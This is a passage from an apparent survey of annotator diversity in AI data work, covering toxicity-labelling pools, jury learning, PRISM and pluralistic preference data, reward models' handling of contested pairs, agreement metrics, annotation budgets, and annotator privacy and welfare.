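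Overall, the pools called comments toxic at very similar rates. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's and didn't differ significantly from the African American pool's. The pools disagreed more about particular comments. On about 12% of them, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control group's by at least one point on a four-point scale, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of those on which the averages matched.

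The researchers then trained one classifier on each pool's labels and tested all three on the same datasets. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
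| HateCheck (test cases for hate-speech detectors) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments (real news comments) | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels did best on two tests and worst on the third, Civil Comments. Ordinary crowdworkers labelled that test, so a model that has learned a different pool's judgements loses points wherever the two pools disagree. Its low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean it handles real comments badly. Goyal and colleagues make a similar point when they ask who gets to decide which toxicity model is best.

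The model trained on LGBTQ labels scored some comments differently from the one trained on control labels. For a comment that supported "the LGBT cause" and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin, the toxicity score fell from 0.52 with control labels to 0.12 with LGBTQ labels. The score rose from 0.34 to 0.66 for a comment that mocked the abbreviation "LGBTQ" by adding letters to it. But it also rose, from 0.39 to 0.73, for a comment disputing the claim that gay people fail to love God, although that comment seems to defend them. On synthetic sentences, the LGBTQ labels made the model less likely to mistake harmless comments containing words such as "queer" for toxic ones. The African American labels made that mistake more common for "gay" and "queer" but less common for "muslim". A pool's experience seems to help most with comments about its own group.

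The researchers selected these examples for their large differences. Because they trained only one model per pool, some of the gaps between scores could come from randomness in training. A stronger test would train several models per pool and grade each one against fresh labels from all three pools.

### Training on the disagreement

Goyal and colleagues avoided the majority vote by training on the share of annotators who called each comment toxic. This is the simplest way to keep variation. If a share q of annotators call a comment toxic and the model predicts a probability p, the usual training penalty is

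−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting its derivative to zero gives p = q, so the model does best by predicting the true share. For comments that 20% of the pool objects to, it learns to predict about 20%. A model trained on the majority votes of five annotators would learn to predict about 5.8% for the same comments. With a prediction of 20%, the developer can decide how to handle the comment, for instance by sending it to a moderator.

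The share of annotators who objected to a comment doesn't show which ones did, so some models predict each annotator's label separately, usually with a final layer or a learned list of numbers for each person. The developer can then average these predictions over all annotators or any subgroup. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) lists several such designs. One uses only the IDs of the annotator and the item, not the text, so it can fill in missing labels in an existing dataset but has no basis for predicting labels for a new comment.

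All such models need past labels from the people they imitate. Orlikowski and colleagues report that, for annotators absent from the training data, the models do no better than one given only the text, and demographic details don't make up for the missing labels. These methods can therefore preserve only the views of people in the pool.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person using the model choose whose votes count. The method works like this:

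1. The dataset keeps every annotator's labels and some of their characteristics.
2. The user decides how many seats on a jury go to annotators with each characteristic.
3. For a new item, the system draws suitable annotators at random and predicts how each of them would label it. It repeats the draw many times.
4. It averages the predictions within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

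Suppose 70% of annotators from the valley would call a comment toxic, compared with 20% of other annotators. On a jury of 12 with two members from the valley, the expected share of "toxic" votes is 28%. It rises to 49% with seven members from the valley and 53% with eight.

Jury learning predicts each juror's vote from that person's own labels, so it doesn't assume that everyone in a group thinks alike. But the jurors never see the comment being judged. If the dataset includes only three people from a group, those three will fill the group's seats on every jury, and the system will treat their personal habits as the group's opinion.

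A more basic objection is that someone must still choose the jury. In the example, moving one seat reverses the verdict, so a company could pick whichever composition gives the result it wants. The method doesn't determine which composition is fair. But an ordinary majority vote also has a jury, made up of whoever accepted the task. Jury learning makes the choice explicit, so others can challenge it if the company publishes it, but that doesn't give the jury the authority that Coyne would reserve for a representative sample.

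### Choosing a chatbot with PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large set of chatbot preference data that covers many countries and links each rating to a detailed profile of the annotator. Its 1,500 annotators, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They chose their own topics, saw up to four replies to their opening message, and rated each one on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

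The top-ranked model depended on who rated the models. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. Participants also asked the models about different things, so a low rating may reflect a hard question rather than a demanding annotator.

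Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. They drew panels from the British and American samples, which roughly matched each country's population, and took each panel's highest-rated model. Larger panels made better choices. All-male American panels tended to choose models that suited the rest of the population less well. Panels of 100 White Americans served the average American slightly better than representative panels of the same size, but served non-White Americans worse.

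Even the most popular model among Americans was a person's first choice only 45% of the time when its reply was one of the four on offer, compared with 25% by chance. A single winner will therefore disappoint many people, however varied the panel. These simulations concern the choice between finished models, so they don't show what training on each panel's ratings would do.

### Varied annotators need varied replies

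Annotators can only choose among the replies they see. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some annotators would prefer a reply that draws on religious faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, both groups have to pick a secular reply, and their disagreement doesn't appear in the dataset.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that this happens all the time. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four replies to each of 20 everyday requests. One was a model's default reply, and the researchers had prepared the other three to represent a balanced position and the two ends of a scale of values. For most requests, the scale was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map,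 which run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression.

In every country, the people's choices varied widely around the balanced position. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

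The comparison exaggerates how much people vary, because each person's score on an axis rests on only about seven choices, if the requests were evenly divided between the two axes. Somebody choosing at random would often score far from the centre, since such scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models answered every request, so their scores vary less by chance. But chance can't explain why people's scores centred on the balanced position while all 21 models leaned to the same side of it.

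The remedy is to generate deliberately varied replies. When four replies were drawn independently, as developers normally do, the set included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. When the researchers asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely.

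To test whether varied replies help training, the researchers took PRISM's opening messages and built three sets of replies: independent replies from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and deliberately varied replies from one model. A GPT-4o judge picked the reply closest to a particular value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent replies, including the set from 21 models, learned almost nothing, beating their original versions on that value only about half the time. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies won around 70% to 90% of the time.

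The experiment shows that a consistent preference can survive training if the replies allow annotators to express it. It doesn't show how much of the variety in real people's preferences would survive. The same judge chose the preferred replies and graded the results, and a judge told to favour tradition does so more consistently than most people would. The researchers have since used the method to collect Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare people's preferences on the same question, which PRISM doesn't allow.

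### Reward models don't notice contested pairs

Variety that reaches the preference data can still disappear in the reward model. Most reward models give each reply a single score r and predict the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The ideal gap between the two responses' scores is 0.41 if 60% of people prefer A, and 2.94 if 95% do. A good reward model would therefore give similar scores to the two responses in a contested pair.

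Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that reward models don't reliably distinguish pairs of replies that annotators disagree about from pairs they agree on. They examined two datasets in which three to five people had compared each pair, and classed 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other as contested. One reward model, trained on combined scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the replies when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite replies. Across all the standard reward models tested, using the gap to identify strongly contested pairs gave AUCs of 0.40 to 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote didn't help.

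A chatbot trained with such a reward model gets almost as much reward for a reply that only some annotators prefer as for one that they all prefer. Many of the disagreements are about style. Length played a part in about four in ten of the pairs of replies that annotators disagreed on, and formatting and vague requests were other common causes. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of these pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Much of the disagreement that reward models miss may therefore have little to do with annotators' nationality or values.

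The researchers instead gave each reply a range of scores, described by an average and a variance, and trained the model to predict how many annotators would choose each answer. A reply that some people love and others hate should get a large variance. This method raised the AUC for spotting pairs of replies that annotators disagreed on to 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and the model still predicted which reply people preferred as well as before. A related method reached 0.65. These scores are better than guessing, but the methods still miss many disagreements.

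Tests can also penalise a chatbot for handling disagreement carefully. In one dataset, a language model acting as the judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs of responses that people disagreed about, about as often as in pairs they agreed on. Researchers also examined the 50 prompts in a popular benchmark that were most likely to divide people. In the 21 cases where some chatbots complied with a request and others refused, the judge always favoured complying. In six other cases a chatbot asked what the user meant, and it lost five.

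### A reward model for each country

Another approach is to give up on a single score for everyone. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM to train separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a general reward model and used it to sort each country's preferences. They dropped most pairs on which the general model already agreed with the local annotator, then gave each remaining pair a weight of

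min(e^((r₊ − r₋)/β), 1)

where r₊ is the general model's score for the reply the annotator preferred, r₋ is its score for the rejected reply, and β is a setting close to 1. If the general model scores the preferred reply one point lower, the pair gets a weight of about 0.37. If it scores it three points lower, the weight is about 0.05.

The table gives the average percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the country's annotators:

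| Reward model | Starting from OpenAssistant | Starting from Tülu 3 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| Trained on all the country's preferences | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Weighted only | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Filtered and weighted, with tuned settings | 63.4 | 61.8 |

The smaller model gained almost five points, but most of that came from ordinary training on the country's data. The larger model hardly improved, and without any local data it was already nearly as good as the best country-specific version of the smaller model. In a separate test against national opinion surveys, the new method raised the similarity score from 83% to 90%, but only for four countries that the researchers selected partly because the method had already done well there.

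Even the five points may not reflect national culture. Oh and colleagues didn't compare Chile's model with one trained on an equal number of PRISM ratings from elsewhere, so the model may have learned what PRISM's participants had in common, such as a preference for very short replies. The test sets also contain few people; a country with 30 participants would have only four or five. All the conversations were in English, which excludes most Chileans and Mexicans. The researchers also warn that a national average can hide minorities within a country.

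The weighting also has a drawback, because it treats a preference far from the general model's as probably an error or an extreme view. A preference that is common in Chile but rare elsewhere would get very little weight, for much the same reason that MACE penalised Vera's labels.

### Changing only the pool

Most studies of chatbots change something else along with the annotators. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) trained models on judgements by native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese about questions on their own cultures. On a ten-point scale, Gemma2-9B's answers improved from 6.5 to 6.9 in Chinese and from 5.3 to 5.8 in Arabic, while Mistral-7B's improved by only 0.1 and 0.3. Training on the native speakers' judgements worked better than training on 3 to 17 times as much general preference data. But the general data contained different questions, so it is unclear how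 much of the benefit came from the annotators. Each culture also had only two to five main annotators, which may be enough to establish facts about customs but not to capture a range of opinion.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came closer to isolating the pool. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics, drawn from one set of 1,761 prompts and replies. They then fine-tuned seven models on an equal number of ratings from each of two contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

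- Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', by 4.9 points.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants', by 4.6 points.

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the effect of fine-tuning itself, which cut toxicity by 24 points when the researchers used everyone's ratings.

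The significance tests show that the differences recur across seven models, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people. A new sample of men and women might produce a different gap. The scores also depend on the standards of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Black participants rated the replies as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so they might disagree with its scores, which were lower on this quality for the models trained on their ratings.

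In Ali and colleagues' study, the choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference to toxicity as the choice between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings cut it by 23, and taking a majority vote cut it by 16. Using only replies on which all raters agreed cut it by 4, partly because people disagreed about 85% of the replies, which left little to train on. Keeping every rating also gave the models more training examples than a majority vote did. Averaging doesn't have that advantage but worked almost as well, which suggests that the majority vote discards useful information.

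*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tested how accurately models simulate the values of people in different countries, before and after training on preference data. The training did not systematically improve accuracy or the balance between countries, whether the labels came from people or from GPT.

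## What does variety cost, and how should a fixed budget be spent?

A varied pool of annotators agrees less often, even when everyone in it works carefully. It also costs more, because learning what each group thinks takes far more labels than finding the majority view. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between labeling more items, which usually gives a better average over the whole dataset, and asking more people about each item, which gives a better picture of how opinion divides on it.

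### Agreement targets punish variety

Suppose a large pool of annotators contains two equal groups. People in the same group always give the same label, but the groups differ on 20% of the items. Two annotators picked at random will come from the same group half the time and agree on every item. Otherwise, they will agree on 80% of the items. Overall agreement is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 80% = 90%, even though nobody has been careless.

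If the smaller group makes up a share s of the pool, overall agreement is

1 − 0.2 × 2s(1 − s)

This gives 100% when s is zero, 96.4% when s is 10% and 90% when s is 50%, so agreement falls as the groups become closer in size. A contract that requires 95% agreement would limit the smaller group to about 15% of the pool.

The drop in agreement looks larger after correcting for chance. If one group labels 10% of the items toxic, and the other labels those items plus the disputed 20% toxic, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.69. A developer who requires an alpha of at least 0.8 would reject this dataset, and could reach that threshold most quickly by dismissing one of the groups.

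Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, that high agreement scores require removing divergent annotators or labels. That is too strong, because clearer instructions also raise agreement. But rewriting instructions takes time and skill that removing an annotator does not.

### Agreement within and between groups

*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a better way to report agreement. For each group, it divides members' agreement with each other by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. A ratio below 1 suggests that the group combines people with different views.

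These figures can separate two pools that have the same overall agreement:

| | Two careful groups that differ on 20% of items | Two groups with the same views and occasional slips |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement within groups | 100% | 90% |
| Agreement between groups | 80% | 90% |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 1 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues used chance-corrected measures instead of raw percentages. To check whether a ratio could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the annotators' demographic profiles and recalculated it each time. They kept each person's labels together, so the test accounts for how a few unusual people can make a whole group look unusual.

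They applied the method to the part of DICES in which 104 Americans rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but gender mattered in combination with race. The ratio was 1.26 for White men and 0.75 for White women, patterns hidden by the ratio of 0.91 for White annotators as a whole. The ratio for White men was the only one in this dataset that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, but there were only nine White men.

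The ratio can also mislead when agreement is low everywhere. In D3CODE, annotators over 50 from China and neighbouring countries had a ratio of 2.2, one of the highest in the study, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14 with each other and 0.06 with everyone else. Developers should therefore publish the two agreement figures and the size of each group alongside the ratio.

A high ratio doesn't show why a group differs. If one country's annotators all came through a platform with better training, that alone would make them agree more with each other. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate such differences from the ones worth keeping. A developer who needs a minimum standard could base it on how consistently each annotator answers repeated items, which doesn't penalise a pool for being varied.

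### What a label costs

The specialist rates of more than $150 an hour that Bianet reports aren't typical. At that rate, Mercor's average payment per contractor would cover less than an hour of work a day.

The price of a label also depends on how long it takes. Suppose a lay annotator costs $12 an hour and a specialist costs $150:

| | 10,000 lay labels | 10,000 specialist labels |
|---|---|---|
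| 30 seconds each | $1,000 | $12,500 |
| 5 minutes each | $10,000 | $125,000 |

Each annotator in VariErr, which asked for written reasons and a later review, spent roughly five minutes per item. At these rates, one specialist label costs as much as 12.5 lay labels. Lay annotators are therefore better value when they have the necessary knowledge. In Snow and colleagues' headline task, for example, about four novices matched one expert.

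Variety adds costs because it requires more people who each do less work. Suppose every new annotator spends ten paid minutes on the instructions and a background survey. If that person then labels 40 items, as each of D3CODE's annotators did, and takes 30 seconds over each, preparation takes up a third of the paid time. With 500 items per person, it takes up 4%.

Each new country also adds fixed costs, such as translating and testing the instructions, finding a platform and arranging payment. If these came to $2,000 per country, 20 countries would cost $40,000 before any labelling. A developer could buy many more quick lay labels in each country for little extra money, so it would make little sense to collect only a handful per country.

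Annotation software can also narrow the pool of annotators. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks don't work. A developer who recruits in those countries without building a phone version will mostly reach people who can afford a computer.

### More items or more annotators?

Suppose a developer can buy 10,000 labels and wants to compare four groups. The budget covers 500 items with 5 annotators per group, or 100 items with 25 per group. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error, depends on what the developer wants to measure:

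| Items | Labels per group on each item | Standard error of a group's rate on one item | Standard error of a group's average rate over all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | up to 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 5 | up to 0.22 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 25 | up to 0.10 | 0.031 |

The "rate" is the share of the group that would call an item unsafe. On a single item, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true rate and K is the number of labels from the group. This error is largest when the group is evenly split.

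For the average over all items, the squared standard error is

(variance between items)/N + (variance within items)/(N × K)

where N is the number of items. The budget fixes N × K, so the developer can't change the part that comes from disagreement within items. Only the part that comes from differences between items depends on the plan, and it shrinks as N grows. The last column of the table assumes that a group's true rate averages 50% and varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.3.

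Even 25 people per group are too few to establish some differences between groups on a single item. If 40% of one group and 60% of another would call an item unsafe, the difference between their measured rates has a standard error of 0.14, which is too large to establish a gap of 0.20. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take 48 people per group, and with four groups the budget would then cover only 52 items.

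The table also assumes that every label comes from a different person, which rarely happens. If the same 25 people from each group label all 100 items, and their general strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the group's average rises from 0.031 to 0.043. Adding items cannot bring it below 0.03, because the average still depends on how strict those 25 people are.

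### Why studies of this choice disagree

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology argue for many more labels per item than the usual three to five in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024). They simulated a pool of annotators and two models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as the annotators' and one whose answers differed slightly from it. They then calculated how many items and answers per item a test would need to show that the first model was better. For many common measures, even 5 to 10 answers per item from the annotators and from each model weren't enough. When the total number of answers was fixed, collecting up to 100 per item on fewer items could work better than spreading them over more items.

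For example, suppose half of all people would call a reply unsafe. A model that imitates people perfectly labels it unsafe half of the time, while a poor model always does. If you compare one answer from each model with one person's answer, both models disagree with the person half of the time, and adding more items of this kind won't separate them. With 25 answers from each model and 25 from annotators, the perfect model's share of "unsafe" answers will typically differ from the annotators' share by about 0.11, and the poor model's by about 0.5.

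*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to categorical labels. On every dataset tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. Extra annotators helped most with measures that use the full spread of answers.

Both studies treated each item's labels as unrelated to those of other items, although the same people usually label many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this by resampling real labels while keeping track of who gave them. They randomly altered 30% of one model's answers and calculated how many labels it would take to show that this model was worse.

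On a dataset of toxic comments, the number of labels needed to show a difference between models rose from 500 to 2,500 when the models were scored by accuracy against the most common label. It rose from 500 to 1,000 when the full spread of answers was compared, and the best number of labels per item rose from 9 to 20. In a similar test on DICES with only 20% of the answers altered, even 50,000 labels were too few to show the difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were enough when comparing the spread of answers. Choosing a measure that uses every label can therefore save more money than any change in recruitment.

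For accuracy on the toxic comments, however, one label per item was best, with or without modelling the annotators. The figure of 20 labels per item is uncertain because each comment in that dataset had only about five real labels, so the simulation had to reuse some of them.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) made the opposite recommendation for machine translation. Professional translators had marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, with three translators checking each translation. The researchers drew many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often repeating a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems it had found significantly different. Studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half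 as many documents.

This fits the formula because a ranking depends on each system's average over many documents. The raters were also trained professionals, and the study never tested more than two ratings per translation. Riley and colleagues warn that their advice may not suit untrained annotators, and they cite a translation study by Graham and colleagues that recommended at least 15 ratings from crowd workers.

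Riley and colleagues also found that rankings improved, with no extra labels, when the same person rated every system's translation of a document. A strict rater then lowered all the systems' scores instead of just one. In English–German, the rankings were about twice as stable as when translations were assigned without this rule.

They also weakly recommend rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread, which is risky for a varied pool. Rescaling removes differences in strictness between individuals, so if one country's annotators really are stricter, it removes that difference too.

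How to spend a budget for training data depends on what the model should learn. Homan and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who concluded in 2014 that collecting more items with one label each is more valuable than collecting several labels per item. But a single label can't show how people's answers vary. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models to predict the spread of answers on items that 100 people had labelled. About ten annotators per item gave most of the achievable improvement in matching the spread, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree about.

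These findings suggest different starting points for different purposes:

| Purpose | How to spend the budget |
|---|---|
| Ranking systems by average score | Many items, one trained annotator for each, and the same annotator for every system's answer to an item |
| Training a classifier to give one answer | Many items with few labels each |
| Training a model to predict how people divide | At least 10 labels per item |
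| Comparing groups on particular items | 25 to 50 people per group on fewer items |

A developer who wants to predict each group's answers separately would presumably need about ten labels from every group.

### Language models as substitutes and as filters

Replacing some annotators with language models would be much cheaper. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether models could predict how people from each quadrant of the Inglehart-Welzel map would judge an item. They trained two models on human labels and instructed two others to imitate people from each quadrant. The test used 7,119 items from DICES, CREHate and D3CODE.

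On DICES and CREHate, the models beat a simple rule of always answering "unsafe". They didn't beat it consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with labels from all four quadrants. For two of those quadrants, every model did about as well as the rule or worse. Saakyan and colleagues conclude that such models shouldn't replace human judgements.

All four were small or inexpensive models, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The test also limited how high any model could score, because some quadrants had supplied only three votes on an item. If 60% of a quadrant would call an item unsafe, the majority of three votes will still be "safe" 35% of the time, and a model that correctly predicted the quadrant's real opinion would lose points. Better evidence would require 25 or more labels per group.

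Models may be more useful for choosing which items to show to a varied panel. Saakyan and colleagues trained two models to separate the culturally sensitive comments in D3CODE, which only one quadrant considered unsafe, from comments that every quadrant considered safe. The better model had an F1 of 0.72. Half of the comments were sensitive, so labeling every comment sensitive would score 0.67. The improvement is statistically significant but small.

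Even a weak filter can save labels. Suppose the model catches 72% of sensitive items and wrongly flags 28% of the others, which would give an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced test. If 10% of a developer's items are sensitive, 22% of the flagged ones will be, so a panel that labels only flagged items finds more than twice as many sensitive items for the same effort. However, it never sees the 28% of sensitive items that the model misses. Real collections also contain items that everybody considers unsafe, which would make filtering harder than it was in the test.

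Annotators shouldn't see the model's suggestions. Munir and colleagues report that people who check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones, because disagreeing takes more effort. If annotators from four countries all started from the same suggestion, it would make them look more alike than they are.

### A two-stage design for 10,000 labels

A developer can also have people do the filtering. Suppose 50 of 500 comments are sensitive, meaning that 70% of one group and 10% of each of the other three would call them unsafe. Only 5% of each group would call the remaining 450 unsafe.

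1. One person from each of the four groups labels every comment, which uses 2,000 labels.
2. The developer picks out the comments on which those four people disagree. These will include about 39 of the 50 sensitive comments (78%) and 83 of the other 450 (19%).
3. The developer adds 44 comments chosen at random from the 378 on which the four agreed.
4. Twelve new people from each group label these 166 comments, which uses 7,968 labels.

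The total is 9,968 labels. Compared with spreading the budget evenly, the two-stage design gives fairly precise results on many more sensitive comments:

| Plan | Sensitive comments that every group labels in depth | Standard error of a group's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 comments, 5 people per group | 50 | up to 0.22 |
| 100 comments, 25 people per group | 10 | up to 0.10 |
| Two stages | about 40 | up to 0.14 |

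The random comments in step 3 are a check on the first stage. With these numbers, only one or two of the 44 should turn out to be sensitive. If five or six do, four people weren't enough to find the sensitive comments.

The developer should estimate the groups' views from the second stage alone. The selected comments were chosen because the first four people disagreed about them, so including those four labels would exaggerate the division. The 166 comments also aren't typical of the original 500, so an average over the whole collection has to give more weight to the randomly chosen comments. Each of them stands for about nine others like it.

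For a much larger collection, a language model could select the comments for the first stage. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using a first stage differently, to find out which annotator characteristics matter. A developer would start with a broad pool, measure agreement within and between groups, and recruit later annotators based only on the characteristics that made a difference. This saves money, but it can't reveal anything about groups missing from the first pool.

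### Why pools stay narrow

*Annotator Diversity in Data Practices* (Kapania and Taylor, 2023) reports interviews with 16 machine-learning practitioners and a survey of 44. Many had thought about how annotators' backgrounds affect labels, but they rarely planned for it when building datasets. *A hunt for the Snark* (Wang, 2023), a summary by one of the project's researchers, describes the obstacles.

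Cost and deadlines were among the obstacles. Teams wanted a working product first, and setting up any annotation process was already expensive. Most practitioners hired through outside platforms and knew little about who did the work. Distance and time zones made it hard to talk to annotators, so practitioners under pressure often resolved inconsistent labels themselves. Privacy rules and company lawyers also limited what they could ask.

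Some practitioners thought diversity was irrelevant because their tasks had definite answers. They may often have been right, since nationality should matter little for drawing boxes around cars. Still, the assumption should be checked, and a pilot with a few dozen items and several people from each group would be a cheap way to do it. The study is too small to show how common each attitude is, but the obstacles it describes are practical, so better arguments for diversity are unlikely to remove them on their own.

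Developers also lose some variety after paying for it. Munir and colleagues cite research in which data cleaning removed categories with few people from 42% of experiments. Small groups are hard to analyse, but developers who plan to compare groups can avoid the problem by deciding in advance how many people each group needs.

### Penalties for honest disagreement

Many platforms let clients reject work and withhold payment. Munir and colleagues report that the risk of losing pay leads annotators, particularly in poorer countries, to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants. They selected papers on how developers choose annotators and handle disagreement, so their review shows that the problem exists but can't establish how widespread it is.

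Vera, the careful annotator from the valley, matched the majority on 70% of comments. If a client paid only for work with at least 80% agreement, she would earn nothing for labelling honestly but could earn the full fee by ignoring insults to her neighbours. The client would then see agreement rise and might conclude that the rule had improved the labels.

Developers can avoid this by paying for all completed work unless they have separate evidence of carelessness, such as random answers to repeated items. They should also tell annotators whose standards to apply, because an annotator who has to guess will probably choose whichever answer seems safest for their pay.

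### Misreported backgrounds

Some crowd workers misreport their backgrounds to qualify for more tasks. Saakyan and colleagues note that others have more than one nationality and may give the one that earns the highest wages. This is another reason to use country of birth or longest residence instead of nationality.

Annotators who lie about their background make groups look more alike. Suppose 70% of a group would call a joke offensive, compared with 20% of everyone else. If a fifth of the people who claim to belong to the group are lying and answer like everyone else, the measured rate falls from 70% to 60%. A developer can make lying less profitable by collecting profiles before advertising a task and not revealing which background it requires. Asking the same background question again weeks later would catch some people who invented an answer.

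### Privacy

More detailed profiles make it easier to identify people. Two genders, five ethnicities, four age bands and 21 countries make 840 possible profiles. If each of 1,000 annotators were equally likely to have any of these profiles, about 30% would be the only person with theirs. In a real pool, the people with unique profiles would mostly belong to small groups, who may also be harmed the most if someone links their names to their opinions on religion or sexuality.

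Protecting annotators' privacy therefore conflicts with giving researchers the disaggregated labels they need. Developers can reduce this conflict by publishing broad regions instead of countries, or by releasing full profiles only to researchers who agree to protect them. In the datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, annotators could decline to answer any question about their background. This protects them, but it leaves gaps in the data if some groups decline more often than others.

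### The burden on minorities

Members of a minority are often best placed to recognise abuse against it, so a developer who matches annotators to content will repeatedly expose them to insults about themselves. Wang reports that Kapania and Taylor's interviewees mentioned annotators' well-being as a concern in tasks with harmful content. Warnings and the right to stop at any time are a minimum, and both datasets in the GRASP study provided them. But the right to stop is of little use to someone who loses the day's pay by using it, so developers should pay for the time already worked and offer other tasks.

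Recruiting more people also helps. Suppose a developer needs 25 labels from a minority group on each of 100 abusive comments. If the developer hires 25 people, each has to read all 100 comments, but with 250 people, each reads only ten. The larger panel costs more to recruit and prepare, but it spares people most of the abuse and gives a steadier average for the group.
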